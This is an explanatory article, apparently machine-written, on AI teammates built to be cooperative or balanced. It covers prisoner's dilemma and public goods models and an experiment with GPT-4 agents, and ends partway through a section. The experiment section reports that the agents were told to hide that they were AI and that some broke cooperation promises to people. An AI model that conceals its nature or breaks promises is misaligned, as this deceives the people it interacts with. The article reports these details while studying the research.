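# Balanced or cooperative AI teammates: whether there is a tradeoff, and how to choose

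## What "balanced" and "cooperative" mean for an AI teammate

An AI teammate is a software agent that works with a person on something both contribute to, such as a report or a shared budget. Its builder can make it cooperative, so that it helps no matter what the person does, or balanced, so that it weighs its own payoff against the person's and stops helping when the help only goes one way. Most people would probably guess that steady help earns more cooperation in return.

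*LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,152 participants. People played a cooperation game against agents that ran on a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. They cooperated with agents that weighed both sides' interests about as often as with other people, but cooperated less with agents whose whole aim was to help.

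People use "balanced" and "cooperative" to describe quite different things, so whether a team has to choose between a cooperative AI and a balanced partnership depends on what the two words mean.

### Dispositions and outcomes

"Cooperative" can describe an agent or a team. Applied to an agent, it names a disposition, meaning what the agent tends to do. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities*, a call for research proposals, separates such tendencies from capabilities: an agent may be perfectly able to cheat a partner and never do it. Three dispositions come up again and again in the research:

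- A cooperative agent aims at the joint payoff or at its partner's good, and helps whatever the partner does.
- A balanced agent weighs its own payoff and its partner's, usually its own somewhat more, and may stop cooperating when the partner does. Wang and colleagues call theirs "fair".
- A selfish agent aims only at its own payoff.

Wang and colleagues describe their cooperative agent both as assisting its human associate and as maximising joint outcomes. These goals conflict when a favour would help the partner a little but harm the team a lot. An agent devoted to the partner should grant the favour, while one that maximises the total should refuse it. The ambiguity did little harm in their game because the agent cooperated almost every time, but it could do more in office work.

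Research groups also use the word "cooperative" differently. The Cooperative AI Foundation wants to distinguish cooperativeness from pure altruism, because others can exploit an agent that always cooperates, and few organisations would deploy one. By that standard, the "cooperative" agent in the experiment is an altruist, and the balanced agent may be closer to what the foundation wants. Some of the apparent conflict between balance and cooperation comes from this difference in usage.

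The team outcomes that matter here are how often people cooperate, how large the joint payoff is, and how evenly the parties share the work and the gains. A balanced team is one in which contributions or payoffs are nearly even. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* starts by separating agents from outcomes. It proposes measuring properties of agents on their own (altruism, exploitability, a preference for ending up ahead of others) and then running experiments to find which outcomes each property causes. The experiments are needed because the outcome can't be inferred from the property alone.

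An AI agent can be fully cooperative on a team whose work is unevenly divided. For example, a person and an agent might have a ten-section report due on Friday without having agreed who writes what. A cooperative agent writes every section the person leaves, so if she writes two, it writes eight and the report goes out on time.

A balanced agent in the same situation writes five sections, asks her for the other five and stops. If she writes them, the split is even. If she still writes only two, the report is three sections short on Friday and the contributions are still uneven. So a balanced agent doesn't guarantee a balanced team. A team with a cooperative agent can also be balanced, since that agent would have written only five sections if she had written the other five unprompted.

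The stronger reasons to object to a lopsided split concern the person rather than the agent, since software doesn't get tired. Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, start from evolutionary theory, where cooperating means giving something up so that someone else benefits. They argue that a person can't get a sense of real teamwork from the AI's contributions alone and must also feel that she is contributing. The agent that writes eight sections leaves her little chance of that. Their argument is a theoretical premise behind their questionnaires, which measure how people perceive a partnership, not how much the team gets done.

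An AI teammate can also change how much effort people put into their work. The Stanford HAI article *When the Best AI Isn’t Necessarily the Best AI* describes a model by the economist Susan Athey in which the right AI for an organisation depends partly on how it affects the people who work with it. In the model, employees work harder to gather the information needed for a good decision when they have the authority to make it. An AI that takes over too many decisions could therefore be a worse choice for the organisation, even if it is the more capable system.

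Whether a division of work is even also depends on how it is measured. Counting sections treats them all alike, though two of them may have taken most of the thought. It also ignores preferences, and an eight-to-two split may suit a person who hates writing. *Fairness and Efficiency in Human-Agent Teams* (2025) examines how an agent should divide tasks between itself and people. Most earlier fairness measures considered only each teammate's capabilities, as seen by an outsider. The study added people's task preferences and took the view of someone on the team, but found that such measures may still not match what people perceive as fair.

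### Social dilemmas and common-interest tasks

Much of the evidence on cooperation with machines comes from simple games in which players earn points worth money. The best known is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn less if they both defect than if they both cooperate. Bazazi et al. (2025), in *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, therefore describe mutual cooperation as the best outcome for the pair and defection as each player's temptation.

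A player in this game may defect out of fear that the other will defect, or to take advantage of a partner they expect to cooperate. A partner that always cooperates removes the fear but not the temptation to exploit it. This makes it less surprising that a purely helpful agent can fail to get others to cooperate.

The public goods game extends the problem to a group. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) used a version in which four players each receive 100 tokens and decide how many to put into a common pot. The experimenters multiply the pot by 1.5 and split it evenly, regardless of who gave what. If everyone gives everything, everyone ends up with 150 tokens. But each token a player contributes returns only 0.375 tokens to that player, so each player does better by keeping their own tokens and taking a share of what the others contribute,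 which economists call free-riding.

One of the four players in that experiment was a program that followed a fixed rule. Depending on the group, it gave everything, gave nothing, or matched the group's average from the round before. These are about the simplest dispositions a player can have. The matching rule is a basic form of reciprocity, which means cooperating with those who cooperate and withdrawing from those who don't.

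Both games are social dilemmas, in which each party gains by not cooperating, though all do better if all cooperate. In a common-interest task, the same result rewards everyone, so nobody can gain while a partner loses. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the two settings by their rewards. Agents on a pure team share a single reward, while agents in a mixed-motive setting have individual rewards that sometimes conflict.

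Partners in a common-interest task can still fail to coordinate. Both may rewrite the same paragraph, or each may wait for the other to begin. Threatening to withdraw help does not fix these failures. A balanced agent's readiness to stop cooperating is useful against a partner who takes advantage of it, but in a pure common-interest task neither partner can gain at the other's expense.

Du and colleagues also point out that training a team of learning programs on one shared score is difficult because the score doesn't show whose action earned it. The same problem arises in judging teams of people and machines, since a team can achieve a high joint payoff even when one member did nearly everything.

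Real jobs rarely fit one type. The Friday report is a common-interest task if the person cares only about getting a good report. If writing it also takes up her evening, she gains by leaving sections to the agent, and the job starts to look like a dilemma. It still differs from a textbook dilemma because the agent has no evening to lose. If using the agent's time has no downside and its sections are as good as hers, an eight-to-two split may be efficient. Whether a result from a dilemma game applies to a job therefore depends on the job's payoffs, not on whether the parties are called a team.

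### The machine penalty

People often cooperate less with a machine than with a person in the same situation, a gap researchers call the machine penalty. It depends on whether they believe their partner is a machine. Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues studied the penalty in *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, using a repeated public goods game with nearly 2,000 participants. Letting players either reward or punish each other raised cooperation with partners they assumed to be machines, but the gap closed only when players could do both.

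The penalty also appears in driving. *To Cooperate or Not to Cooperate*, a meta-analysis of 24 articles with 5,778 participants, found that people drive slightly less cooperatively around autonomous vehicles than around vehicles with human drivers, by about a fifth of a standard deviation.

The penalty varies across games and countries. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) interpret earlier research as showing it most clearly in one-shot games without communication. In their own experiment, which used repeated games and a chat before play, people cooperated with an AI no less than with another person. Mutzner and colleagues found no detectable effect of labelling the fourth player an AI when players saw only the group's total. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* compared 600 people in Japan with 604 in the United States and found the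 penalty only among the Americans.

Anwar and Georgalos cite earlier experiments in which people expected an AI to be as cooperative as a human but still cooperated with it less, and felt less guilt about exploiting it. This suggests that doubt about whether an AI will cooperate doesn't fully explain why people hold back. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, describe this in terms of obligation. People may feel less bound to return the favour even when an agent follows a cooperative strategy.

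The penalty is a difference in how people treat a machine and a person, while the puzzle about helpful agents concerns how people treat different machines. In the main part of the experiment by Wang and colleagues, participants knew that every agent was a machine, so that label can't by itself explain why they treated the cooperative agent and the balanced one differently. The label may have widened the difference, if people who feel little guilt about exploiting machines take most from the machine that never pushes back.

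### What "self-interest" means for software

A balanced agent weighs its own payoff, which in the research can mean a score, a principal's interest, or a persona.

In a game, the program collects points as a human player does, and its "own interest" is its own point total. Similarly, in reinforcement learning, an agent's own interest is its total reward. The designer writes a rule that gives the agent a numerical reward for each action in each situation, and training adjusts the agent to collect more.

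A principal is the person or organisation whose interest an AI agent acts for. Suppose two departments share a budget and one of them sends an AI agent to bargain over it. The agent's "own" payoff is that department's money, so every concession leaves the department with less. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* tested a similar situation, in which an AI decided in place of a human partner, sometimes because that person had delegated the choice. In all five games, people made choices that led to lower payoffs than the choices they made when dealing with a human decision-maker.

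A persona is a character that a designer describes to a language model in words. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the three kinds of agent ran on the same model and differed only in their role-play prompts, which described a character in broad terms but never told the agent to cooperate or defect. "Self-interest" here is prompt text that shifts the model's choices.

None of these meanings requires the agent to have wants of its own. Yasseri and colleagues define cooperation as behaviour that supports joint outcomes, and they don't claim that a machine's motives resemble a person's. Selfishness can also be defined by behaviour, so that an agent is selfish if its choices depend only on its own score and not on its partner's.

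The meanings differ in who gets hurt, though. Exploiting an agent with a principal takes money from a person or a firm, while exploiting a persona in a laboratory game takes points from a character in a prompt. It would be risky to assume that people behave the same way in both cases. An ordinary office assistant usually has no separate interest to weigh against the user's, because its principal is the user or the user's employer. To make such an assistant balanced, a designer has to give it one, perhaps a cap on its share of the work or a duty to the rest of the team.

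### Three versions of the tradeoff claim

With dispositions and outcomes apart, the suspected tradeoff turns out to be at least three claims:

- (a) A more cooperative agent draws less cooperation from people.
- (b) A more cooperative agent makes contributions or gains less even.
- (c) Making an agent balanced costs joint output or the human's own payoff.

Claim (a) is about how people respond, and a fair test changes the agent's disposition while keeping the game, the label and the chance to talk the same. Claim (b) can hold even where (a) fails. If the person writes two sections of the report with either agent, her behaviour hasn't changed, but the split is eight to two with the cooperative agent and five to two with the balanced one.

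A tradeoff also requires (c). If balance brought more cooperation or a more even split and had no downside, the balanced agent would be the better design. The two costs in (c) can also move in opposite directions. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player earns most by defecting against a partner who cooperates, so people may cooperate least with the agent that leaves them richest. Given the same figures, a designer who answers to the user and a designer who answers to the whole team could therefore choose different agents.

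## What game theory and simulations predict

Whether a balanced agent costs anyone anything is partly a matter of arithmetic, and the arithmetic needs a game with numbers in it. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, an earlier version of the article on the 1,152 participants, give the points that each player could earn in one round of their prisoner's dilemma:

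| | Agent cooperates | Agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Human cooperates** | 70 each | human 10, agent 80 |
| **Human defects** | human 80, agent 10 | 40 each |

The human gains 10 points by defecting against an agent that cooperates (80 instead of 70) and 30 by defecting against one that defects (40 instead of 10). The pair earns 140 points if both cooperate, 90 if only one does and 80 if neither does, so even one-sided cooperation raises the total slightly.

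### Joint payoff and the human's payoff

Suppose the agent cooperates in a share *a* of rounds and the human in a share *h*, and neither can tell what the other is about to do. Both then cooperate in *ah* of the rounds, only the agent in *a*(1 − *h*), only the human in *h*(1 − *a*), and neither in (1 − *a*)(1 − *h*). Multiplying each share by its payoff and adding up gives the averages per round:

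- Joint payoff: 80 + 10*a* + 10*h* + 40*ah*
- Human's payoff: 40 + 40*a* − 30*h* + 20*ah*
- Human's lead over the agent: 70(*a* − *h*)

The joint payoff rises when either party cooperates more. The human's payoff rises with the agent's cooperation and falls with her own, because the 20*ah* she gets back is less than the 30*h* she gives away. Her lead over the agent disappears only when the two cooperate equally often.

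In an example with invented rates, a cooperative agent cooperates in every round, and people cooperate with it in 40% of rounds. A balanced agent cooperates in 90% of rounds, and people cooperate with it in 55%.

| Average per round | Cooperative agent (*a* = 1, *h* = 0.40) | Balanced agent (*a* = 0.90, *h* = 0.55) |
|---|---|---|
| Joint payoff | 110 | 114.3 |
| Human's payoff | 76 | 69.4 |
| Agent's payoff | 34 | 44.9 |
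| Human's lead | 42 | 24.5 |

If people kept cooperating at 40%, the balanced agent's occasional defections would lower the pair's joint payoff by 2.6 points a round. Each extra percentage point of human cooperation adds back 0.46 points, so the balanced agent has to raise *h* from 0.40 to about 0.457 to make up the loss. That is a fairly small increase, and the 55% in the example is well above it.

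With an agent that cooperates 90% of the time, though, the human earns 76 − 12*h*, so if she cooperates at all she gets less than the 76 points she had with the cooperative agent. In this example the cooperative agent draws less cooperation (claim (a)) and leaves the gains less even (claim (b)). Claim (c), that balance lowers payoffs, holds for the human but not for the pair.

Which agent is better therefore depends on whether the agent's payoff matters to anyone. If its points belong only to a character in a prompt, the human's 76 points may be the only payoff that matters. If it bargains for another department, the joint payoff is the right measure. A designer could also give the agent's points less weight than the human's. With these figures, the two agents score equally when a point for the agent is worth about 0.61 of a point for the human.

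The formulas assume that the two players choose independently, which is doubtful for an agent that tries to predict whether its partner will cooperate. If its predictions are at all accurate, the two will cooperate in the same rounds more often than by chance. In the balanced example, matching their cooperative rounds as closely as possible would raise the joint payoff to 116.5 and the human's payoff to 70.5. The human's lead would stay at 24.5 because it depends only on the two cooperation rates.

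### A dislike of unequal outcomes

The cooperation rates so far are assumptions. In a single round, someone who cares only about her own points should defect against either agent, so a theory can predict cooperation only if it assumes she has another motive.

One candidate is inequity aversion, a dislike of unequal outcomes whether one is behind or ahead. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt turned it into a formula in 1999. With two players, a person's satisfaction with an outcome is:

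own payoff − α × (points she is behind) − β × (points she is ahead)

α is how much she minds each point she falls behind, and β is how much she minds each point she gets ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is between zero and one and no larger than α, so people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead.

Against an agent that always cooperates, she can cooperate and get 70, the same as the agent, or defect and get 80, which is 70 more than the agent gets. Defecting is worth 80 − 70β to her, so she cooperates if β is greater than 1/7, or about 0.14. Her dislike of being behind doesn't matter here, because an agent that always cooperates never gets more than she does.

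An agent that cooperates 90% of the time can leave its human partner behind. In one round out of ten she would cooperate alone, earn 10 points and finish 70 behind. The threshold for cooperation is therefore higher, and she cooperates only if β, her dislike of being ahead, is greater than about 0.19 + α/9, where α is her dislike of being behind. She needs a β of about 0.21 if she dislikes both equally, and about 0.30 if she strongly dislikes being behind (α = 1).

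Under inequity aversion, anyone who would cooperate with the balanced agent would also cooperate with the cooperative one, and some people would cooperate only with the cooperative one. This favours the cooperative agent, which is the opposite of what the 2026 experiment found.

The prediction could fail if people care less when a machine falls behind than when a person does, which in the model means a lower β towards machines. Money games offer some evidence for this. A β that is lower for every machine reduces cooperation with both agents but doesn't reverse their order, and if everyone's β drops below 1/7, nobody cooperates with either.

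The model predicts less cooperation with the cooperative agent only if β is lower towards that agent than towards the other. This is plausible, because an agent that presents itself as a helper may give people the impression that its losses don't matter, whereas holding out for its share may suggest that they do. Fehr and Schmidt's formula doesn't include this effect, since it depends only on the payoffs and not on a partner's motives.

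### Direct reciprocity

An agent that meets the same person again can respond to what she did last time. Reciprocity is "direct" when it benefits the agent through future dealings with the same partner.

An unconditional cooperator can't deter defection, because a person who defects against it earns 80 points in every round instead of 70, however long the game lasts.

Now take an agent that cooperates until the person defects once and then defects for good. Let δ be the chance that there will be another round. If she always cooperates, she can expect 70/(1 − δ) points in total. If she defects at once, she gets 80 points in the first round and 40 in each later one, which comes to 80 + 40δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation does at least as well when:

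70 ≥ 80(1 − δ) + 40δ, which means δ ≥ 0.25

A one-in-four chance of meeting again is therefore enough for cooperation to earn her at least as many points as defection. At δ = 0.9, which gives ten rounds on average, she earns 700 points by cooperating with this agent and 440 by defecting. With the unconditional cooperator, she earns 700 points over the same ten rounds by cooperating and 800 by defecting, and defecting earns her more however likely they are to meet again.

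If the agent withdraws cooperation permanently, a single slip or misread instruction leaves both players on 40 points for the rest of the game. A designer would almost always want an agent that copies the person's previous move instead. It deters her just as well, because the threshold is still 0.25, and it goes back to cooperating once she does.

The calculation also assumes that she knows how the agent will respond. If she doesn't, she may have to defect once to find out. If everyone knows which round is the last, the threat doesn't work in that round, which weakens it in earlier rounds.

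Simulations of repeated play suggest that a few well-designed agents can increase cooperation across a whole population. In *Special Agents Can Promote Cooperation in the Population*, Wang, Han and Han (2011) added agents with their own strategies to a group of self-interested players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation rose without any change to the rules or the original players. The special agents also shared knowledge with one another, which gave them an advantage over an agent with knowledge only of its own partner.

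### Strong reciprocity

Wang and colleagues attribute the difference between the agents in the 2026 experiment to strong reciprocity, which means reciprocating even when there is nothing to gain from it later. Direct reciprocity can't explain the difference, because people met a new partner in every round and knew it, so an agent had no later round in which to reward or punish the same person.

Strong reciprocity can come from ordinary preferences. Even in a game played only once, a person with a β above 1/7 will cooperate with a partner she is sure will cooperate and defect against one she is sure will defect.

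An agent that puts some weight on its partner's payoff behaves in much the same way. When the human cooperates, the agent's cooperation costs it 10 points and gives her 60. When the human defects, it costs the agent 30 and gives her 40. Suppose the agent values one of her points at half of one of its own:

- If it expects her to cooperate, her gain is worth 30 to it and the cost is 10, so it cooperates.
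- If it expects her to defect, her gain is worth 20 and the cost is 30, so it defects.

With this weighting, the agent cooperates whenever it estimates the chance of her cooperating at above one third. This conditional behaviour follows from the weight and the payoffs, without a programmed rule about retaliation. In this game, an agent that maximises the joint payoff, counting both payoffs equally, cooperates whether or not she does, because 60 is more than 10 and 40 is more than 30.

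This explains why a balanced agent acts as it does, but not why a person would cooperate with it more. In a single round with simultaneous choices, the agent chooses before it observes the person's move. A self-interested person should therefore defect even against a strong reciprocator, unless the agent can predict her choice.

If the agent matches her actual choice with probability *q*, cooperating earns her 10 + 60*q* on average and defecting earns her 80 − 40*q*, so cooperating earns her more when *q* is above 0.7. Players who can talk before they choose give each other some clues about what they will do. But she would also have to believe that the agent can predict her choice that accurately, and people who have just promised to cooperate may be quite confident that it can't.

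### Simulated populations

In evolutionary simulations, successful players have more imitators or offspring, so their behaviour spreads. *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents* (Hintze and Adami, 2024, later published in *npj Complexity*) compares three rules for AI agents that play a public goods game with simulated people. Each simulated person has a single trait, its probability of contributing.

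There are 1,024 of these players, and all start with an even chance of contributing. They play in groups of five, where each contributor puts 1 into a pot that the game multiplies by a factor *r*. Players with higher scores are more likely to pass on their probability of contributing to the next generation. One time in a hundred, a mutation replaces that probability with a random value. Hintze and Adami ran the simulation for 10,000 generations, repeated it 100 times for each setting, and varied how many of a player's four partners were AI agents.

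Without AI agents, a player who contributes 1 gets *r*/5 back. The player therefore loses by contributing unless *r* is at least 5, although the group gains whenever *r* is above 1. Hintze and Adami measured how far each rule lowered the threshold of 5.

**AI agents that must always cooperate** raised overall cooperation only through their own contributions. The players contributed no more than before, because a player's own contribution returns *r*/5 no matter how much the others put in. Generous partners make her richer without giving her any reason to contribute.

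**AI agents that the players control** didn't lower the threshold either. Each player got a second trait that set how often the AI agents around it cooperated. Evolution raised this trait, but the players went on defecting. A player lost nothing by making the agents cooperate, because the contributions came from the agents. Hintze and Adami compare this to a driver who programs a self-driving car to let her in from a slip road and loses nothing when that car waits. Michigan State University's *Study asks*, a news article on the research, describes this rule as making matters worse, but the paper reports an unchanged threshold.

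**AI agents that imitate the player** lowered it a lot. If a share ρ of her four partners copies her, a contribution of 1 brings in those partners' contributions as well, and her return is *r*(1 + 4ρ)/5. For a group with *k* partners, contributing pays when:

*r* ≥ (*k* + 1)/(ρ*k* + 1)

In groups of five, the threshold drops from 5 to 2.5 when a quarter of the partners are imitators, and to about 1.67 when half are. When all the partners are imitators, the threshold falls to 1 and the dilemma disappears. The simulations matched the formula.

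An AI agent that imitates behaves conditionally, as a balanced one does, so the study supports balance over unconditional help. It probably overstates how well this would work in a real group, because every imitator instantly and perfectly copies the one player whose score is counted. In a group of three people and two AI agents, the agents can't copy all three people at once. If they contributed the average of what the three contribute, the threshold would be 3 instead of 1.67. With only one AI agent, even perfect imitation may not be enough. In the four-player game from Mutzner and colleagues' experiment, one partner who perfectly copied a given player would lower that player's threshold from 4 to 2, still above the game's multiplier of 1.5.

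#### When unconditional help does better

A different assumption about learning can reverse the ranking. In *Discriminatory or Samaritan*, Booker, Miranda and colleagues (2023) simulated a one-shot prisoner's dilemma among 100 human players and a varying number of AI agents. A "Samaritan" AI always cooperates, while a "discriminatory" AI recognises what its partner is about to do and does the same. Players occasionally compare scores with another player and may copy that player's behaviour. The intensity of selection is a setting that controls how much the difference in scores affects the decision to copy.

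When scores mattered little, Samaritans produced more human cooperation, even in smaller numbers. When scores mattered a lot, discriminatory agents produced more. On payoffs alone, discriminatory agents give players a much stronger incentive to cooperate. A player who meets one earns 70 points by cooperating and 40 by defecting, while a player who meets a Samaritan earns 70 by cooperating and 80 by defecting.

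Samaritans have an advantage because players in this model can copy AI agents as well as people, and a Samaritan always gives them a cooperator to copy. A discriminatory agent behaves as its partner does, so a defector who meets one sees only defection. This effect cannot occur in Hintze and Adami's model because its players never copy AI agents.

The two studies therefore disagree about whether people pick up habits from machines. Booker and colleagues' case for Samaritans is strongest when players hardly look at scores, and such players would copy almost any behavior that is common enough. This seems a weak basis for expecting people with money at stake to become more generous because their software is. The study also came out of a five-day workshop, and Booker and colleagues call some of its network results preliminary.

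#### Tasks with a target

In many jobs the group needs a certain amount of work, and anything beyond that adds little. *The art of compensation* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2022) models this with groups of six in which a minimum number of members must contribute. If too few do, there is a high risk that everyone loses everything. Some members are AI agents with a fixed probability of contributing, and the others gradually copy whoever is doing best.

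The adaptive players compensated for the AI agents. When enough agents contributed reliably to meet the target by themselves, the other players had no reason to contribute. When the agents seldom contributed and the risk was high, the others made up the difference, and over 90% of groups still met a target of three contributors. The exception was a target of five contributors out of six, where cooperative agents made the target achievable and the other players contributed more.

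The Friday report has this structure. Once a balanced agent has stopped at five sections, the person may well write the rest even if she doesn't care about fairness, because the report now depends on her. But if the remaining sections were far too much for her, an agent that stopped early would only convince her that finishing was hopeless.

The effect of unconditional help thus depends on the game's payoffs. In Hintze and Adami's public goods game, help leaves a person's incentive to contribute unchanged. It removes that incentive in a task with an easy target, but can create one when the target is hard. In the prisoner's dilemma in the table, a person who receives help still gives up 10 points by cooperating, compared with 30 without help. A result about "cooperative AI" in one of these games therefore can't be assumed to hold in another without checking the payoffs.

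#### How far to trust the simulations

Simulated players can't tell that a partner is a machine and have no feelings about being used, so a machine penalty appears only if the modeller builds it in. Booker and colleagues allow for one version, in which players copy AI agents less readily than they copy people. Hintze and Adami acknowledge that their model leaves out some effects of emotions, social norms and biases on human choices. More generally, *Social preferences in the public goods game* notes that simulations that replace people with programs need realistic behaviour to give credible results.

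These models also address a different question from a designer's. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* separates how cooperation emerges among selfish learners from how to design an agent that cooperates well with partners unlike itself. Evolutionary models mostly address the first. They can identify rules that make cooperation advantageous, and the same paper argues that mechanisms that work through payoffs should work however the players learn. But the models can't predict whether a given person will notice the rule or how many rounds she will need to respond to it.

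### Help that weakens effort

In an office, an AI teammate and a person usually want roughly the same result, and a person who "defects" is more likely to do so by putting in too little effort. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models a firm that must choose among projects without knowing which are good. The harder an employee works to find out, the more likely she is to succeed. The firm also has an AI that finds the firm's favourite project with probability *E* and doesn't tire. If neither finds anything, no project goes ahead.

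If the AI has the final say, the employee's work matters only when the AI fails, which happens with probability 1 − *E*. The better the AI, the less often her effort makes a difference, so she works less. If she has the final say, her own findings always count, but she can still fall back on the AI. She then works at least as hard as when the AI decides, and hardest when she dislikes what the AI would choose.

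The simplest version of the model gives a sense of the size of the effect. Say that the employee's favourite project is worth 80% as much to the firm as the firm's own favourite, and that the AI has the final say. Taking the value of the best project as 100, the firm can expect:

| Chance that the AI finds the best project | Employee's chance of finding a project | Firm's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
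| 0% (no AI) | 100% | 80 |
| 37.5% | 62.5% | about 69 |
| 75% | 25% | 80 |
| 90% | 10% | about 91 |

These illustrative figures follow from the paper's formulas. The firm loses by adopting an AI that is right less than 75% of the time, even if the AI costs nothing to run. Below 37.5% accuracy, every improvement in the AI's accuracy makes the firm worse off.

Athey and colleagues conclude from this that a firm may do better with an AI that is deliberately less reliable than it could be, if an employee's effort is valuable and drops sharply as the AI improves. Where the employee keeps the final say, the firm may even benefit from an "antagonistic" AI, whose choices she dislikes enough to do the work herself. Stanford HAI gives the example of biased hiring managers. An unbiased AI could push them to read every application so that they can argue for the candidates they prefer. They would work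 harder, but the firm would be no closer to unbiased hiring.

An antagonistic AI and a balanced teammate both leave a person worse off for doing nothing, but through different mechanisms. Athey's employee would respond the same way to an unreliable search engine, and she doesn't resent doing less or feel that she owes the AI anything. If the only problem is getting people to put in effort, a designer doesn't need an agent with interests of its own.

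Designers may also be able to keep people thinking without making the AI less helpful. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models a person who can accept an AI's answer or work the problem out herself. Even if she is the better judge, she accepts the answer when the accuracy she could add isn't worth the effort. For example, someone who would be right 85% of the time might reasonably accept an AI that is right 80% of the time if checking takes an hour. The paper proposes restoring the motive to think by giving people a bonus for decisions they make independently.

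Whether a better AI harms a firm depends on how steeply the employee's effort falls as the AI improves. Athey and colleagues show that the firm always gains from a better AI if effort responds only weakly, or if the employee's goals are far enough from the firm's. Their model takes how effort responds as given, and measuring it requires people doing real work.

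## The experiment that compared fair, cooperative and selfish agents

The theories in the last section differ on which agent people should cooperate with more. Inequity aversion points to the cooperative agent, while reciprocity gives some reason to expect more cooperation with the balanced one. Wang and colleagues compared the two in a laboratory, along with a selfish agent and human partners. They ran the sessions from March to May 2024, and *National Science Review* published the results in April 2026.

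### How the experiment worked

The 1,152 participants were students at five Chinese universities, about 20 years old on average. Each sat in a separate cubicle, read the rules and took a quiz on them before playing. The experiment had eight versions, with 144 people in each. The partner was a person, a balanced agent, a cooperative agent or a selfish agent, and each kind appeared both with and without a label. In the labelled versions, the instructions described partners as "humans" or "intelligent machines". In the unlabelled versions, participants knew only that a partner could be either.

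Everyone played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma whose payoffs appear in the last section, with a new anonymous partner each time. In each round, the two players sent each other two messages and then chose separately between options neutrally named A (cooperate) and B (defect). They then saw both choices and both scores. The messages were not binding, so a player could promise to cooperate and still defect.

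Each point was worth 0.06 yuan. A participant who defected against a cooperating partner gained 10 points, or 0.6 yuan (about 8 US cents). If the partner was another student, that student lost 60 points, or 3.6 yuan. If the partner was a machine, nobody lost any money.

The three agents ran on GPT-4, which OpenAI had released a year earlier. Wang and colleagues print the descriptions of their characters in the supplement:

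- The cooperative agent plays a human who wants to maximise both players' payoffs, cares about the partner's feelings, and assists rather than competes.
- The balanced agent plays a "fair-minded" human who wants to maximise its own payoff but also cares about fairness and about both players' payoffs and feelings. The description adds that this character puts its own feelings and benefits first.
- The selfish agent plays an "individualistic" human who wants only to maximise its own payoff, and who neither assists nor competes.

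The rest of the prompt, which was the same for all three, instructed the model to work through the payoffs, settle on an ideal pair of choices, and write a message to persuade the partner. Messages had to be colloquial and no longer than 20 words, and they could not reveal that the writer was an AI, even in the labelled versions, where participants already knew. Before choosing, the model reviewed the messages and the results of its earlier rounds with other people, and considered whether to trust this partner.

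### What people did

People cooperated with the balanced agent about as often as with other people, and less often with the other two agents. Wang and colleagues measured these differences with Cohen's d, which divides the gap between two averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. In the labelled versions, d relative to human partners was −0.11 for the balanced agent, −0.52 for the cooperative agent and −0.97 for the selfish one. The difference for the balanced agent could be due to chance (p = 0.3).

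Comparing the balanced agent with the cooperative one tests claim (a), that people cooperate less with a more cooperative agent. The share of rounds in which people cooperated was 13.1 percentage points higher with the balanced agent (confidence interval 3.8 to 22.3 points). The claim therefore holds in the labelled versions, though the difference could be anywhere from slight to large.

The supplement also gives figures on promises and on what participants thought of their partners, whom they rated on a scale from −3 to 3:

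| Labelled versions | Human partner | Balanced agent | Cooperative agent | Selfish agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' cooperation, compared with human partners | – | −3.8 points | −16.9 points | −26.5 points |
| Rounds with an agreement to cooperate | 75.5% | 87.5% | 81.1% | 79.7% |
| Agreements the participant broke | 45.2% | 56.8% | 68.2% | 79.2% |
| Agreements the agent broke | – | 9.6% | 0% | 71.7% |
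| Average guess at other participants' cooperation | 37.2% | 53.6% | 38.6% | 22.4% |
| Trustworthiness | −0.6 | 1.5 | 2.4 | −1.4 |
| Fairness | −0.6 | 1.4 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| Intelligence | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.6 |

The 75.5% agreement rate reported for human pairs is doubtful because it doesn't match the significance tests printed beside it, which would fit a rate of about 80%.

Participants declared an intention to cooperate 83.3% of the time, and every agent did so at least 99% of the time, according to *Large Language Models Overcome the Machine Penalty When Acting Fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024), the first version of the article. The selfish agent broke most of its agreements. Participants also broke more than half of their agreements with any machine, including the cooperative agent, which kept all of its own.

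The article's title says that balanced agents "overcome" the machine penalty, which is a little too strong. Participants broke 56.8% of their agreements with the balanced agent, against 45.2% of those with other people, a difference far too large to be chance. Overall cooperation was nearly equal partly because the balanced agent reached more agreements. The experiment didn't detect a difference in overall cooperation, but there could still be one. The confidence interval for the difference runs from 5.4 points in the balanced agent's favour to 13.1 points in favour of human partners, so the data can't rule out a penalty as large as the gap between the balanced agent and the cooperative one.

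Participants also rated the cooperative agent as fairer than the "fair" agent, and as more trustworthy, likeable and cooperative. They rated it lower only on intelligence. They thought poorly of their human partners' trustworthiness but cooperated with them the most. If a company had tested these agents by asking users which one they liked and trusted, the cooperative agent would have won easily.

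### What the payoffs must have been

Cooperation rates alone aren't enough to judge claim (c), that balance reduces joint output or the human's own payoff. Wang and colleagues report no average payoffs and show the raw cooperation rates only in a chart, without numbers. The numbers they do report still narrow down both the payoffs and the cooperation rates considerably.

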